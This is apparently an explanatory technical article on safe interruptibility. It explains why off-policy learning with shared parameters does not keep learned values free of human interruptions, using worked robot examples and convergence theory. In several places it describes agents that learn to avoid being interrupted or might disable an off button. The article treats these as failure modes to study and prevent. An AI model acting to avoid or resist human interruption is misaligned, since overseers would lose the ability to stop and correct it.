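# Why off-policy learning with function approximation does not shield learned values from interruptions

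## What does it mean to learn off-policy while being interrupted?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect as much reward as it can. Some methods learn off-policy, which means they estimate how well one way of acting would do while the agent acts in another. This matters for safety because a human supervisor sometimes has to override an agent in the middle of its work. The simplest off-policy learners, which keep a separate estimate for each action in each situation, can go on learning their task correctly however often that happens. Most learners of practical interest compute their estimates from shared parameters, as a neural network does, and for them off-policy learning alone does not guarantee this.

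### A robot that a human keeps switching off

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) introduces the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6. It can also go outside, which earns nothing in itself, and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because carrying is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a human has to shut the robot down quickly and bring it back inside, for a reward of 0. Each attempt at carrying therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so a robot that learns from this experience has an unintended incentive to stay indoors.

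Staying indoors is a mild outcome. An agent that expects reward from the activity being interrupted may also learn to prevent interruptions, for example by disabling the off button. Discarding the interrupted experience is not a simple fix because, as Orseau and Armstrong remark, doing so is likely to introduce its own bias.

A state describes the agent's situation (here, inside or outside), an action is something the agent can do in that state, and a reward is the number it receives after acting. In a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of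 rewards after taking action a in state s and following a particular policy from there on. An action's value therefore depends on how the agent will behave afterwards.

A simplified version of the task, which is not part of the original example, illustrates this with one job per episode and γ = 0.9. Sorting indoors gives a reward of 0.6, carrying outdoors gives 1, and stopping outdoors gives 0. Each of these ends the episode. If the robot always carries once it is outside, going out is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If a shutdown ends half of the trips, going out is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Sorting is worth 0.6, which is between these two values, so the robot's choice at the door depends on which of them it learns.

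### Interruptions as forced actions

So far, we have treated the shutdown as part of the environment, like the rain. The robot sets out to carry a box and receives a reward of zero. In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, the human instead temporarily replaces the agent's behaviour, without changing the environment or the agent's observations, so that it looks as if the agent had itself decided to stop.

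An interruption scheme has three parts. A function I(s), between 0 and 1, expresses whether state s calls for an interruption; it might equal 1 when the robot is on the verge of a cliff, or when an operator has sent a signal by remote control. A number θ, also between 0 and 1, sets an upper bound on the probability of interrupting. And an interruption policy, π_INT, chooses the actions for as long as the agent's own policy π is out of action. Together they turn π into a mixed policy:

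INT_θ(π)(a | s) = θ·I(s)·π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a | s)

With probability θ·I(s) the interruption policy picks the action, and otherwise the agent's own policy does.

Suppose that the robot can observe the weather, so that "outside" splits into a dry yard and a wet yard. Let I equal 1 in the wet yard and 0 everywhere else, let the interruption policy always stop, and let θ be 0.9. Without interruptions, the robot carries 95% of the time and stops 5% of the time, because it occasionally explores by trying an action other than the one it prefers. In the dry yard, these probabilities stay the same. In the wet yard, the robot carries with probability 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%, and stops the other 90.5% of the time.

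If θ were always 1, every interruption would take effect. An agent that always has to stop in the wet yard never learns what carrying there is worth, which can keep it from ever reaching the best policy. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ start lower and rise towards 1 as the agent learns. They also stress that I and θ determine whether an interruption takes effect once someone has pressed the button, not how often a human presses it, so both are part of the agent's design.

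### Two update rules that differ in one term

The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the actions in the data. For an interrupted agent, this is the mixture INT_θ(π) rather than the agent's own policy π. The target policy is the one whose values the learner is trying to estimate. Learning is on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy when they differ.

Sarsa is a classic on-policy algorithm, and Q-learning is a classic off-policy one. Both learn from single steps of experience, in which the agent executes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. After each step, both move the estimate Q(s, a) toward a target by a fraction α, the learning rate, of the distance between them. The target combines r with the learner's current estimate, at s′, of the rewards that will follow. Using this estimate instead of waiting for the rest of the episode is called bootstrapping.

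Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The two rules differ only in the term that follows γ. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent takes next. Q-learning uses the highest-valued action b available in s′, whether or not the agent takes it. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2025) derives Q-learning from Sarsa by making this substitution. The target policy of Q-learning is therefore greedy, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest estimate.

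Suppose the robot has just walked out into the rain, and its estimates for the wet yard are already correct, 1 for carrying and 0 for stopping. The interruption policy now makes it stop. To update the value of going outside, Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot took, stopping, so its target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. Q-learning uses the highest-valued action, carrying, even though the robot didn't take it, so its target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Averaged over dry and wet days with the probabilities given above, Sarsa's target is about 0.47, compared with about 0.86 without interruptions. Since sorting yields 0.6, the interruptions alone are enough to make the Sarsa robot stay indoors. The Q-learning target is 0.9 with or without interruptions, so the Q-learning robot goes out.

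This depends on recording the action the robot executed in an interrupted step, "stop", rather than the "carry" it would have chosen. If the log paired the zero reward with "carry", Q-learning too would learn that carrying in the rain is nearly worthless, and the interruption would again be part of the environment, as in the original story.

### From a table to shared parameters

So far Q has been a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. A table doesn't work for a robot that sees through a camera, because the robot will hardly ever receive the same image twice. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula Q_w(s, a), which may be a weighted sum of a few measurements or a large neural network. The formula typically has far fewer parameters w than there are states. An update changes w, which changes the estimates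 for many states at once. This lets experience in one state inform the estimates for similar states, but it also means that the estimates can no longer vary independently.

Two states are enough to see this. Change the example in one respect: let carrying pay 1 in the dry yard but only 0.5 in the wet yard, because some of the boxes get soaked. A table has an entry for each and ends up with 1 and 0.5. Now take a crude approximator that stores a single number w for carrying, whatever the weather. Let w be 0.6 and α be 0.1. After one dry-weather carry,

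w = 0.6 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.64.

The estimate for carrying in the wet yard has also risen to 0.64. It is now further from the truth, even though the robot has learned nothing new about wet yards. A carry in the rain would lower w again. In the long run, w fluctuates around a value between 0.5 and 1, closer to the value that fits whichever yard supplies more of the updates.

The relevant quantity is the state-visitation distribution d, which measures how often each state, or each state-action pair, occurs in the training data. For pairs, d(s, a) is how often the agent is in s multiplied by the probability that the behaviour policy then takes a. An interruption can change both factors. It replaces the agent's action, and because a different action usually leads to a different state, it also changes which states come next. For example, if someone carries a robot indoors, it won't visit the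 far end of the yard that afternoon.

In the two-yard example, interruptions change only the action. Without them, half of the carries take place in the rain. Under the scheme above, with its 95% in the dry yard and 9.5% in the wet one, that share drops to one in eleven. As a result, w will settle closer to 1, because most of the updates that used to pull it down have disappeared. This happens even though the rewards and the target for a carry in either yard are unchanged.

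The same structure is present in large systems. Q-learning with a neural network, as Murphy presents it, adjusts w to reduce a squared error averaged over a store D of past experience:

L(w) = average over (s, a, r, s′) in D of [ r + γ max_b Q_w(s′, b) − Q_w(s, a) ]²

The behaviour policy determines what is in D, and so how much weight each squared error carries in the average, even though the policy does not appear inside the brackets.

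### What an update aims at and where it lands

Each update moves the estimate for one state-action pair towards a target. Once the agent has executed a in s, the environment supplies r and s′, and the current estimates supply the maximum used in the target. The target is the same whether the agent chose a itself, was exploring, or was being controlled remotely by a human. This is the sense in which learning is off-policy, but the behaviour policy still determines which state-action pairs are updated.

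Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) write in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which presents a collection of small test environments for safety problems, that if interruptions override the agent's actions, then off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning are safely interruptible because they are "indifferent to the behavior policy". This is right about the target. It is nearly right about the final values in a table, which do not depend on how often each state-action pair comes up, provided, as Murphy notes, that the agent keeps visiting every pair without end. But for a learner with shared parameters, the stated reason does not support the conclusion, because how often each pair comes up can change w. In the same paragraph, Leike and colleagues describe a core of the problem as the discrepancy between the data that the agent would have seen without the interruption and the data that it does see. That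 discrepancy is a difference in d, which taking a maximum in the target does not remove.

Reinforcement learning specialists have long made this distinction for reasons unrelated to interruptions. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* describe two off-policy problems, "One about the future, one about the present". The slides call the first problem, which concerns targets, easy, and the second, which concerns the distribution of states to update, hard.

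The value of the Q-learning target can depend on the behaviour policy, even though the rule for computing it does not. The target contains max_b Q_w(s′, b), which depends on w, and w is the product of all the earlier updates, wherever they fell. With shared parameters, d can therefore affect the targets through bootstrapping, which makes matters worse for the interrupted learner.

Suppose a Q-learner is trained twice in the same environment, with the same reward function, the same formula Q_w and a log that records executed actions. In one run θ is 0, so the learner is never interrupted, and in the other it is trained under an interruption scheme. The question is whether the two runs arrive at the same values or, if not, whether they at least agree on which action is best in each state. The weaker agreement would be enough for many purposes, because safe interruptibility is a property of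 behaviour. The learner should come to act as if no one would ever interrupt it again, and errors in its values do no harm as long as they leave the ranking of the actions intact. Orseau and Armstrong proved that tabular Q-learning has this property in the limit, under conditions on exploration and on θ. Their proof assumes finitely many states and a separate entry for each state and action, but Q_w has no separate entries.

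## Why do interruptions leave no trace in a table of values?

Orseau and Armstrong's proof for tabular Q-learning relies on every state-action pair occurring infinitely often and on each update changing only one table entry.

### What safe interruptibility requires

Let an agent run for t steps under an interruption scheme, so that its behaviour policy is INT_θ(π), and let s_t be the state it has reached. Now suppose that the interruptions stop for good. From s_t onwards, the agent's own policy π has a value V^π(s_t), the expected discounted reward from there on, and the best possible policy has a value V\*(s_t). Orseau and Armstrong call π safely interruptible, in the strong sense, if the gap between the two closes:

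V\*(s_t) − V^π(s_t) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

This has to hold for every function I and every interruption policy. The designer may choose the bounds θ_t to suit that function and policy, as long as θ_t tends to 1. A weaker version only requires the gap to vanish on average over time. Orseau and Armstrong prove the weaker version for an idealised, uncomputable agent that can learn in any deterministic computable environment.

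The definition does not constrain the reward that the agent collects while people keep interrupting it, so that reward may stay low forever. The definition also applies only in the limit, so a safely interruptible learner may behave badly for any finite length of time.

For Q-learning, Orseau and Armstrong assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time. The last condition excludes irreversible accidents. The theorem therefore does not cover a robot that can drive off a cliff and get stuck at the bottom, although Orseau and Armstrong give the edge of a cliff as an example of a place to interrupt.

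The remaining assumptions concern the learning rate. Each pair has its own rate α_t(s, a), which is zero at every step where the agent does not execute a in s. The rates for each pair must add up to infinity, so that the learner can overcome an initial error of any size. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that random noise in the targets averages out. A common choice is 1/N, where N is the number of times the agent has executed that pair, which meets both conditions because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … does not. The rates for a pair can add up to infinity only if the agent tries that pair infinitely often.

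### Exploring in spite of the interruptions

Without interruptions, such visits are easy to arrange. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) describes policies that are "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE). Such a policy never stops trying every action, but in the limit it takes the one with the highest estimate. One example is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise the highest-valued one. Let ε be c/n at the n-th visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1. If there are m actions, each has a probability of at least c/(mn), and these probabilities add up to infinity over all visits. By the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, the agent then takes each action infinitely often with probability 1.

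Orseau and Armstrong adapt this condition to interruptions as int-GLIE, which requires the agent's own policy π to become greedy in the limit and the mixture INT_θ(π), which determines the executed actions, to try every state-action pair infinitely often. If the interruption policy never takes some action in a state where I = 1, the agent can explore that action there only when the interruption fails to take effect. Exploration therefore selects it with probability (1 − θ)·ε/m. Both 1 − θ and ε shrink over time. If ε fell as 1/n and 1 − θ as 1/√n, their product would fall as 1/n^1.5. These probabilities would have a finite sum, so the agent would eventually stop exploring that action.

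Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that avoid this, with constants c and c′ above 0 and at most 1:

- ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n, where n counts the visits to the state in question;
- ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, where t counts all the agent's steps.

Under the first schedule, the product is cc′/(mn), which declines as 1/n, as before. Under the second, the chance of reaching a given state and trying a given action there within a fixed number of steps falls only as a power of log t, so the sum is again infinite.

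They leave open whether θ could rise faster. For a table, the same sums give part of the answer. Combining θ = 1 − 1/n with ε = 1/log n still works, because the sum of 1/(n log n) is infinite, though only just. With θ = 1 − 1/n², no exploration rate is high enough, because the agent can then expect to act for itself on only about 1.6 visits over its entire life.

### Why the frequency of updates drops out

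If every state-action pair occurs infinitely often, Orseau and Armstrong's theorem follows in three steps. First, the table converges to the correct values Q\*. Second, the agent's own policy becomes greedy with respect to that table, and therefore optimal. Third, θ tends to 1, as the definition requires. Interruptions could disrupt only the first step.

The correct values are those of the best uninterrupted policy, and they satisfy

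Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[ max_b Q\*(s′, b) ],

where E averages over the possible next states s′. Write Δ_t(s, a) for the error Q_t(s, a) − Q\*(s, a). Subtracting Q\* from both sides of the Q-learning rule gives

Δ_{t+1}(s, a) = (1 − α_t(s, a))·Δ_t(s, a) + α_t(s, a)·F_t(s, a),

F_t(s, a) = r + γ max_b Q_t(s′, b) − Q\*(s, a).

F_t is the error in the target. Its average over next states is γ times the average difference between max_b Q_t(s′, b) and max_b Q\*(s′, b). The difference between two maxima can't exceed the largest difference between corresponding entries, so the average error in a target is at most γ times the largest error in the table.

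Suppose the largest error in the table is 1 and γ is 0.9. The average target for each entry is then off by at most 0.9, and once the agent has updated every entry often enough, the entries are also off by at most 0.9, apart from noise. A second round of updates reduces this bound to 0.81, and after 22 rounds it is below 0.1. A round ends only when the rarest state-action pair has had enough updates, so interruptions can make it much longer. They don't change the factor by which the error shrinks, because the behaviour policy in these equations determines only which α_t(s, a) is above zero at each step.

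This step of the proof also needs a separate entry for each pair. When α_t(s, a) is zero, the first equation reduces to Δ_{t+1}(s, a) = Δ_t(s, a), so the error of an unvisited pair does not change. This does not hold when pairs share parameters, because progress on one pair can undo progress on another, as when the carry in the dry yard spoiled the estimate for the wet one. Singh and colleagues list storage in a lookup table among the conditions of their theorem and explicitly state that they do not address function approximation.

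The bound on F_t also requires that, given the executed action, the next states in the log occur with the environment's own probabilities. Overriding an action doesn't change those probabilities, but deleting interrupted episodes distorts them. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post, illustrates this with a small environment in which every episode that passes through a certain state is missing from the data.

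The two-yard robot earns a reward of 1 in the dry yard and 0.5 in the wet yard, each half the time, so going out is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. If interruptions occur on nine in ten wet trips and someone deletes those episodes, one wet trip remains for every ten dry ones. The learned value of going out then rises to 0.9 × 10.5/11, or about 0.86, and further training does not correct it. If the interrupted episodes are kept, half of the recorded trips still lead to the wet yard, because the interruption comes after the robot has arrived there, and the entry for going out converges to 0.675.

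### How Sarsa keeps the trace, and how to remove it

In Sarsa the target contains the value of the next executed action, so the interruption scheme affects F_t itself. If exploration fades out while θ stays fixed, the table approaches the solution of

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[ θ·I(s′)·Q(s′, π_INT) + (1 − θ·I(s′))·max_b Q(s′, b) ],

where Q(s′, π_INT) is the average value of the actions that the interruption policy takes in s′. Because θ is part of the equation, more data only brings the learner closer to values that take the interruptions into account.

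Orseau and Armstrong use an environment with two states and γ = 0.5 to show that this can change behaviour. The agent starts in s1, where action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps it there. Action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to s2, where a again gives 1 and b gives 0. An interruption can occur only in s2, and it forces the agent to take b.

Without interruptions, always taking a is best. It pays 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Always taking b in s1 is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Now let interruptions take effect in s2 with probability θ. The policy of always attempting a earns 1 at the first step and 1 − θ on average at the second, discounted by half. Everything after that is worth at most 0.5, even if no further interruption ever occurs. The total is less than

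1 + 0.5·(1 − θ) + 0.5,

which is 1.75 at θ = 0.5 and lower for any larger θ. Staying in s1 still earns 1.8, since no one interrupts the agent there. Sarsa therefore learns to take b and stay away from s2. If the interruptions then stopped, it would be forgoing 0.2 in value at every step, and the gap in the definition would never close. Keeping θ small is no way out, because the definition requires it to approach 1.

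Sarsa has correctly learned that, as long as the interruptions continue, 1.8 is better than anything it could get by going to s2. But the designer wanted it to learn the task, not the best response to being interrupted. Q-learning assigns 2 to action a in s1 and 1.9 to action b, whatever θ is, and keeps going to s2, where it is interrupted.

Orseau and Armstrong's variant, Safe Sarsa, corrects Sarsa by drawing a new action a′ for the target from the learner's own policy π, whatever action the agent executes next. The target then no longer depends on the interruption scheme, and under the int-GLIE condition Safe Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning. For the warehouse robot, Safe Sarsa raises the average target for going outside from 0.47 to 0.86, and the average rises towards 0.9 as the robot explores less.

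### Any rule that changes the agent's actions

Replacing the agent's policy at random, with a probability that depends on the state, is only one way of overriding it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the result to a much larger class of overrides. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function to the usual model, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability of executing action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Orseau and Armstrong's mixture is one such function. Another removes forbidden actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest. P_A may depend on the whole policy, so it can also represent a supervisor who runs the policy in simulation and steps in if the agent misbehaves there.

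The equation for Q\* given above contains only rewards, transitions and the maximum over actions, so P_A does not appear in it. From this Langlois and Everitt conclude that a table and a policy solve the optimality equations of the modified process exactly when they are optimal for the original, unmodified process. They then prove that Q-learning converges to Q\* with probability 1 if every state-action pair occurs infinitely often. The agent submits a policy, observes which action the environment executed, and updates the entry for that action.

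Langlois and Everitt prove the same for a version of Sarsa that draws a′ from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does. They class this algorithm as on-policy, and conclude that the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning does not predict which algorithms ignore modifications. Their disagreement with earlier work is partly about labels. If the behaviour policy includes the interruptions, an interrupted Safe Sarsa learner is off-policy, because it estimates the value of a policy other than the one it executes. Under either label, whether an algorithm ignores modifications depends on whether its target contains P_A.

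Ordinary Sarsa can do worse here than in the two-state example, because its equations may have no solution. Langlois and Everitt describe a case in which the supervisor replaces one action only when the policy chooses it with certainty. That action has the highest value when the policy chooses it with probability less than one, but not when the probability is one, so no policy is greedy with respect to its own values.

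All of this depends on treating an intervention as a change to the action, not to the environment's dynamics. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment that treated interventions as a change to the dynamics. A human expert could halt the policy with an emergency stop, and the learner counted each stop as the end of the task. Interventions carried no penalty, but they cut off all further reward, so the policy learned to avoid them and its success rate collapsed.

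The theorems also assume that the learner can observe the state. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the modified-action process to simulated drones that observe only part of the surrounding traffic and rely on a memory of past observations. In these simulations, an override during a flight alters the memory and raises the risk of collision after the drone regains control.

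The condition that every pair comes up infinitely often is harder to meet than in Orseau and Armstrong's setting. Langlois and Everitt warn that no general rule ensures it, and that an ε-greedy policy may fail to explore when something modifies its actions. If P_A gives a forbidden action probability zero, the agent can explore half the time and still never execute that action, so the action's entry keeps its initial value. Orseau and Armstrong could prove that their agents explore because θ leaves every action some chance of being executed, but an arbitrary P_A need not have such a parameter.

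### How much data the guarantee costs

Even where θ works as intended, an agent that visits a state infinitely often may try an action there very few times in any realistic period. For example, suppose the agent has four actions in a state where interruption is always requested (I = 1). Under the first of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, with both constants equal to 1, ε is 1/√n and θ is 1 − 1/√n at the n-th visit.

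Consider an action that the interruption policy never takes and that the agent does not currently rate highest. The agent executes it only if the interruption fails to take effect, which has probability 1/√n, if it then explores, which also has probability 1/√n, and if its random choice falls on this action out of the four. The probability is

(1/√n) × (1/√n) × (1/4) = 1/(4n).

Over a million visits, the expected number of tries is a quarter of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000. That sum is about 14.4, so the agent tries the action about 3.6 times on average. It acts for itself on about 2,000 of the million visits and explores on about 14 of those. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of visits and compares the results with those for an agent that explores at the same rate but is never interrupted.

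| Visits to the state | Expected tries, with interruptions | Expected tries, without | Chance of no try at all, with interruptions | Chance that an interruption fails at the last visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 26% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 50 | 8% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 | 500 | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| 100,000,000 | 4.7 | 5,000 | 0.8% | 0.01% |

The total number of visits must grow about 55-fold for each further expected try, so the expected number of tries reaches ten only after about 10^17 visits. The theorem still holds, because the sum goes to infinity. But after a million visits to the state, the entry for this action is an average of three or four noisy targets, most of them from early in training, when the rest of the table was still wrong.

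The second schedule provides far more data. If the agent spent a million steps in this one state, it would try the action about 1,560 times, but an interruption would still fail about 7% of the time at the end of that period. The first schedule's drawback is that θ is 0 on the first visit, so the button has no effect then. Since θ applies only once someone has pressed the button, each time the interrupted agent tries the action, a human has asked it to stop and it has carried on.

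Theory for finite amounts of data leads to a similar conclusion. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, consider tabular Q-learning from a single stream of experience under a fixed behaviour policy. To bring every entry within a small distance δ of its true value, the learner needs a number of steps of the order of

1 / ( μ_min · (1 − γ)^4 · δ² ),

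leaving out logarithmic factors. Here μ_min is the long-run frequency of the rarest state-action pair, the smallest value of d. A matching lower bound shows that this dependence is a real property of the algorithm.

Suppose the agent spends 1% of its steps in the interrupted state and explores 5% of the time. Without interruptions, it takes a given unfavoured action there once in 8,000 steps. If interruptions don't change how often the agent enters the state, it takes that action once in 80,000 steps with θ fixed at 0.9, and once in 800,000 with θ at 0.99. If this state-action pair is the rarest, the data requirement grows tenfold at θ = 0.9 and a hundredfold at θ = 0.99. At θ = 1 the frequency is zero, and *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) points out that the general bound is then vacuous.

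The learning rate matters as well. Szepesvari's *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* derives an upper bound on the error for the common choice 1/N. When γ is close to 1, the bound shrinks as t^(−R(1−γ)), where R is the frequency of the rarest pair divided by that of the most common one. For γ = 0.9 and equal frequencies, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many steps. If the rarest pair is ten times rarer than the most common, it takes 2^100 times as many, or about 10^30. Actual learning may be faster than the bound, and Chen and colleagues get a much weaker dependence on the frequencies by using a constant rate tuned to the length of the run. In both analyses, though, the frequencies strongly affect how long the learner takes to reach the final table, even though they don't affect the values in it.

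## How can the same target give different values when different states are visited?

When states share parameters, the learner has to compromise between them, and the states visited more often count more. How often each state is visited therefore affects the final values, which it would not do if a table stored a separate value for each state.

### A compromise weighted by frequency

Consider first a learner whose targets stay fixed. Let y(s, a) be the average target for a state-action pair. The learner minimises

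L(w) = Σ d(s, a)·[ y(s, a) − Q_w(s, a) ]²,

where the sum runs over all pairs. A pair that makes up 10% of the data has a weight of 0.1. If several pairs share a single parameter w and nothing else, setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σ d(s, a)·y(s, a) / Σ d(s, a),

the frequency-weighted average of their targets. In the earlier example, where carrying pays 1 in the dry yard and 0.5 in the wet one, w settles at 0.75 without interruptions. With them, there are ten dry carries for every wet one, and w settles at (10 × 1 + 0.5)/11, or about 0.95.

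In a table, the learner can bring every term of the sum to zero separately, and the weights then make no difference.

### The fixed point of a learner that bootstraps

With bootstrapping, the targets themselves depend on w. The standard case for analysis is a linear approximator with a fixed target policy π. Each pair has a list of k numbers, its features φ(s, a), and the estimate Q_w(s, a) is the sum of these features multiplied by the k parameters in w. If there are n state-action pairs, the equations need the following symbols:

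- Φ is a table of features with n rows and k columns, one row for each pair, so that Φw lists all n estimates. Φᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped.
- D is an n × n matrix with the frequencies d(s, a) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- r lists the average immediate reward for each pair.
- P_π is an n × n matrix. Its entry for (s, a) and (s′, a′) is the probability that a in s leads to s′, multiplied by the probability that the target policy then chooses a′.

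The list of average errors in the estimates, measured against their own targets, is r + γP_πΦw − Φw. Each update moves w in proportion to the error at one pair and to that pair's features. Averaged over the data, the updates cancel out when

ΦᵀD( r + γP_πΦw − Φw ) = 0.

Solving for w gives the temporal-difference (TD) fixed point,

w = ( ΦᵀD(Φ − γP_πΦ) )⁻¹ ΦᵀD r,

provided the inverse exists. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, write the equation in this form, with the long-run frequencies of the behaviour policy in D.

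If people interrupt the agent and the log records the executed actions, only D changes, while r and P_π stay the same. (For Sarsa, P would contain the mixed policy INT_θ(π) instead of π.)

For a table, D cancels. Φ is then square and invertible, and if every pair occurs in the data, D is invertible too. The inverse of the product is the product of the inverses in reverse order, so

w = Φ⁻¹(I − γP_π)⁻¹D⁻¹(Φᵀ)⁻¹ΦᵀD r = Φ⁻¹(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r,

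where I is the identity matrix. The estimates Φw are therefore (I − γP_π)⁻¹r, the exact values of the target policy, whatever the frequencies.

When there are fewer parameters than pairs, Φ is not square and has no inverse, so this step fails. The fixed-point condition then gives k equations for n errors. Each equation requires only that a weighted sum of errors be zero, so a positive error at one pair can offset a negative error at another. If one pair occurs four times as often as the other, its error must be a quarter of the size. Changing the frequencies therefore changes the errors and w, unless some w makes all n errors zero (the realizable case).

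D stays in the equation whichever algorithm is used to solve it. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) compares three methods. TD learning takes one step towards each set of targets. Fitted Q-iteration solves the whole weighted regression before recomputing the targets. Learners with a target network, a copy of the parameters used only for computing targets, take several steps towards each set. The paper shows that all three methods solve the same linear system, which contains D, but multiply both sides of it by different matrices. The choice of method can decide whether the learner reaches a solution.

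### A robot that stops going out

The difference in values can change what an agent does. In an invented example, a robot starts indoors, where "stay" gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode. "Go out" gives no reward and leads with equal probability to cell A or cell B of a yard. In either cell, the robot can "return" for a reward of 4 or "carry" a load for a reward of 8 in A but only 2 in B. Both actions end the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and the robot explores by choosing its actions uniformly at random.

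The robot's approximator has one parameter for carrying and one for returning, both shared across the cells, and a separate parameter for each of the two indoor actions. Without interruptions, half of the carries happen in each cell, so the estimate for carrying is (8 + 2)/2 = 5. Returning is worth 4. Q-learning uses the higher of these two values in its target, so going out is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. This is more than 4, so the robot goes out.

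Now suppose that forklifts cross cell A, and that a human forces the robot to return on three out of four visits there. The robot would have chosen to carry on half of its visits, and now manages to on one in eight. In B it still carries on half. For each carry in A, the data contain four in B, and the estimate becomes

(1 × 8 + 4 × 2)/5 = 3.2.

The learned value of returning is now higher than that of carrying. Going out is therefore estimated at 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the robot stays indoors. If the interruptions stopped and it kept this policy, it would earn 4 per episode instead of the 4.5 it could get by going out and carrying.

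A table with separate entries for A and B converges to 8 for carrying in A and 4 for returning in B, so going out is worth 0.9 × (8 + 4)/2 = 5.4, with or without interruptions. With shared parameters, the value is only 4.5 even without interruptions, because the robot can't carry in one cell and return in the other. The interruptions therefore account only for the drop from 4.5 to 3.6.

To an observer, the robot seems to have learned to avoid being interrupted, as the Sarsa robot did. But if the human forces the return in B instead, the weights reverse. The estimated value of carrying rises to (4 × 8 + 1 × 2)/5 = 6.8 and that of going out rises to 6.12, so the robot now overrates the place where people interrupt it. The next table gives the estimates for other interruption probabilities.

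| Probability of a forced return | Carry, interrupted in A | Go out, interrupted in A | Carry, interrupted in B | Go out, interrupted in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| 0.25 | 4.57 | 4.11 | 5.43 | 4.89 |
| 0.50 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 6.00 | 5.40 |
| 0.75 | 3.20 | 3.60 | 6.80 | 6.12 |
| 0.90 | 2.55 | 3.60 | 7.45 | 6.71 |
| approaching 1 | 2.00 | 3.60 | 8.00 | 7.20 |

With interruptions in A, the robot stays indoors once the probability exceeds about 0.31. Safe interruptibility requires θ to approach 1. In this example, that leads to the bottom row, where the estimate for carrying reflects only the cell without interruptions.

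The overestimate from interruptions in B does no harm in this example, because the robot would have gone out anyway. It would do harm if the reward for staying in were 5. The uninterrupted robot would then correctly stay in, since with shared parameters it can get only 4.5 outside, but the interrupted robot would go out because it would expect 6.12.

Nobody interrupts the robot indoors, and "go out" has its own parameter, which the learner fits exactly to its target. The error arises in the yard, where A and B share parameters, and bootstrapping carries it back to the decision at the door. A designer who looked for distortion only in the states where interruptions happen could therefore miss its effect on behaviour.

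### Small changes in behaviour, large changes in value

The published examples hold the target policy fixed and vary d, the same quantity that interruptions change, though they do not involve interruptions. *Consistent On-Line Off-Policy Evaluation* (Hallak and Mannor, 2017) uses a chain of 100 states in which every step moves the agent one place left or right. The target policy moves right with probability 0.51, and the behaviour policy moves left with probability 0.51. States in the right half give a reward of 1 and the others 0, with γ = 0.99. The true value under the target policy is 0.21 at the left end and 99.97 at the right end.

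The approximator uses a single constant as the value of every state in the chain. Its fixed point is 11.92 with data from the behaviour policy and 88.08 with data from the target policy, even though the learner estimates the value of the target policy in both cases.

The formula explains the two numbers. The estimate is the same in every state, so the estimate for the next state does not depend on which way the agent moves, and the equation reduces to

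w = Σ d(s)·r(s) / (1 − γ).

This is 100 times the share of time that the data spend in the right half, which is 11.92% when the behaviour policy generates the data and 88.08% when the target policy does. The equation no longer contains the target policy, so in this extreme case using the correct off-policy target makes no difference to the answer. A learner evaluating the behaviour policy on that policy's data would also arrive at 11.92.

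Small interruptions would be enough to produce this gap. Suppose the agent follows the target policy and a supervisor sometimes forces a step to the left, with the same probability in every state. To reduce the chance of moving right from 0.51 to 0.49, the supervisor must override about 4% of the steps. Each override moves the agent only slightly, but the effects accumulate along the chain. The agent spends about 4% of its time in the rightmost state under the target policy and only about 0.08% under the behaviour policy.

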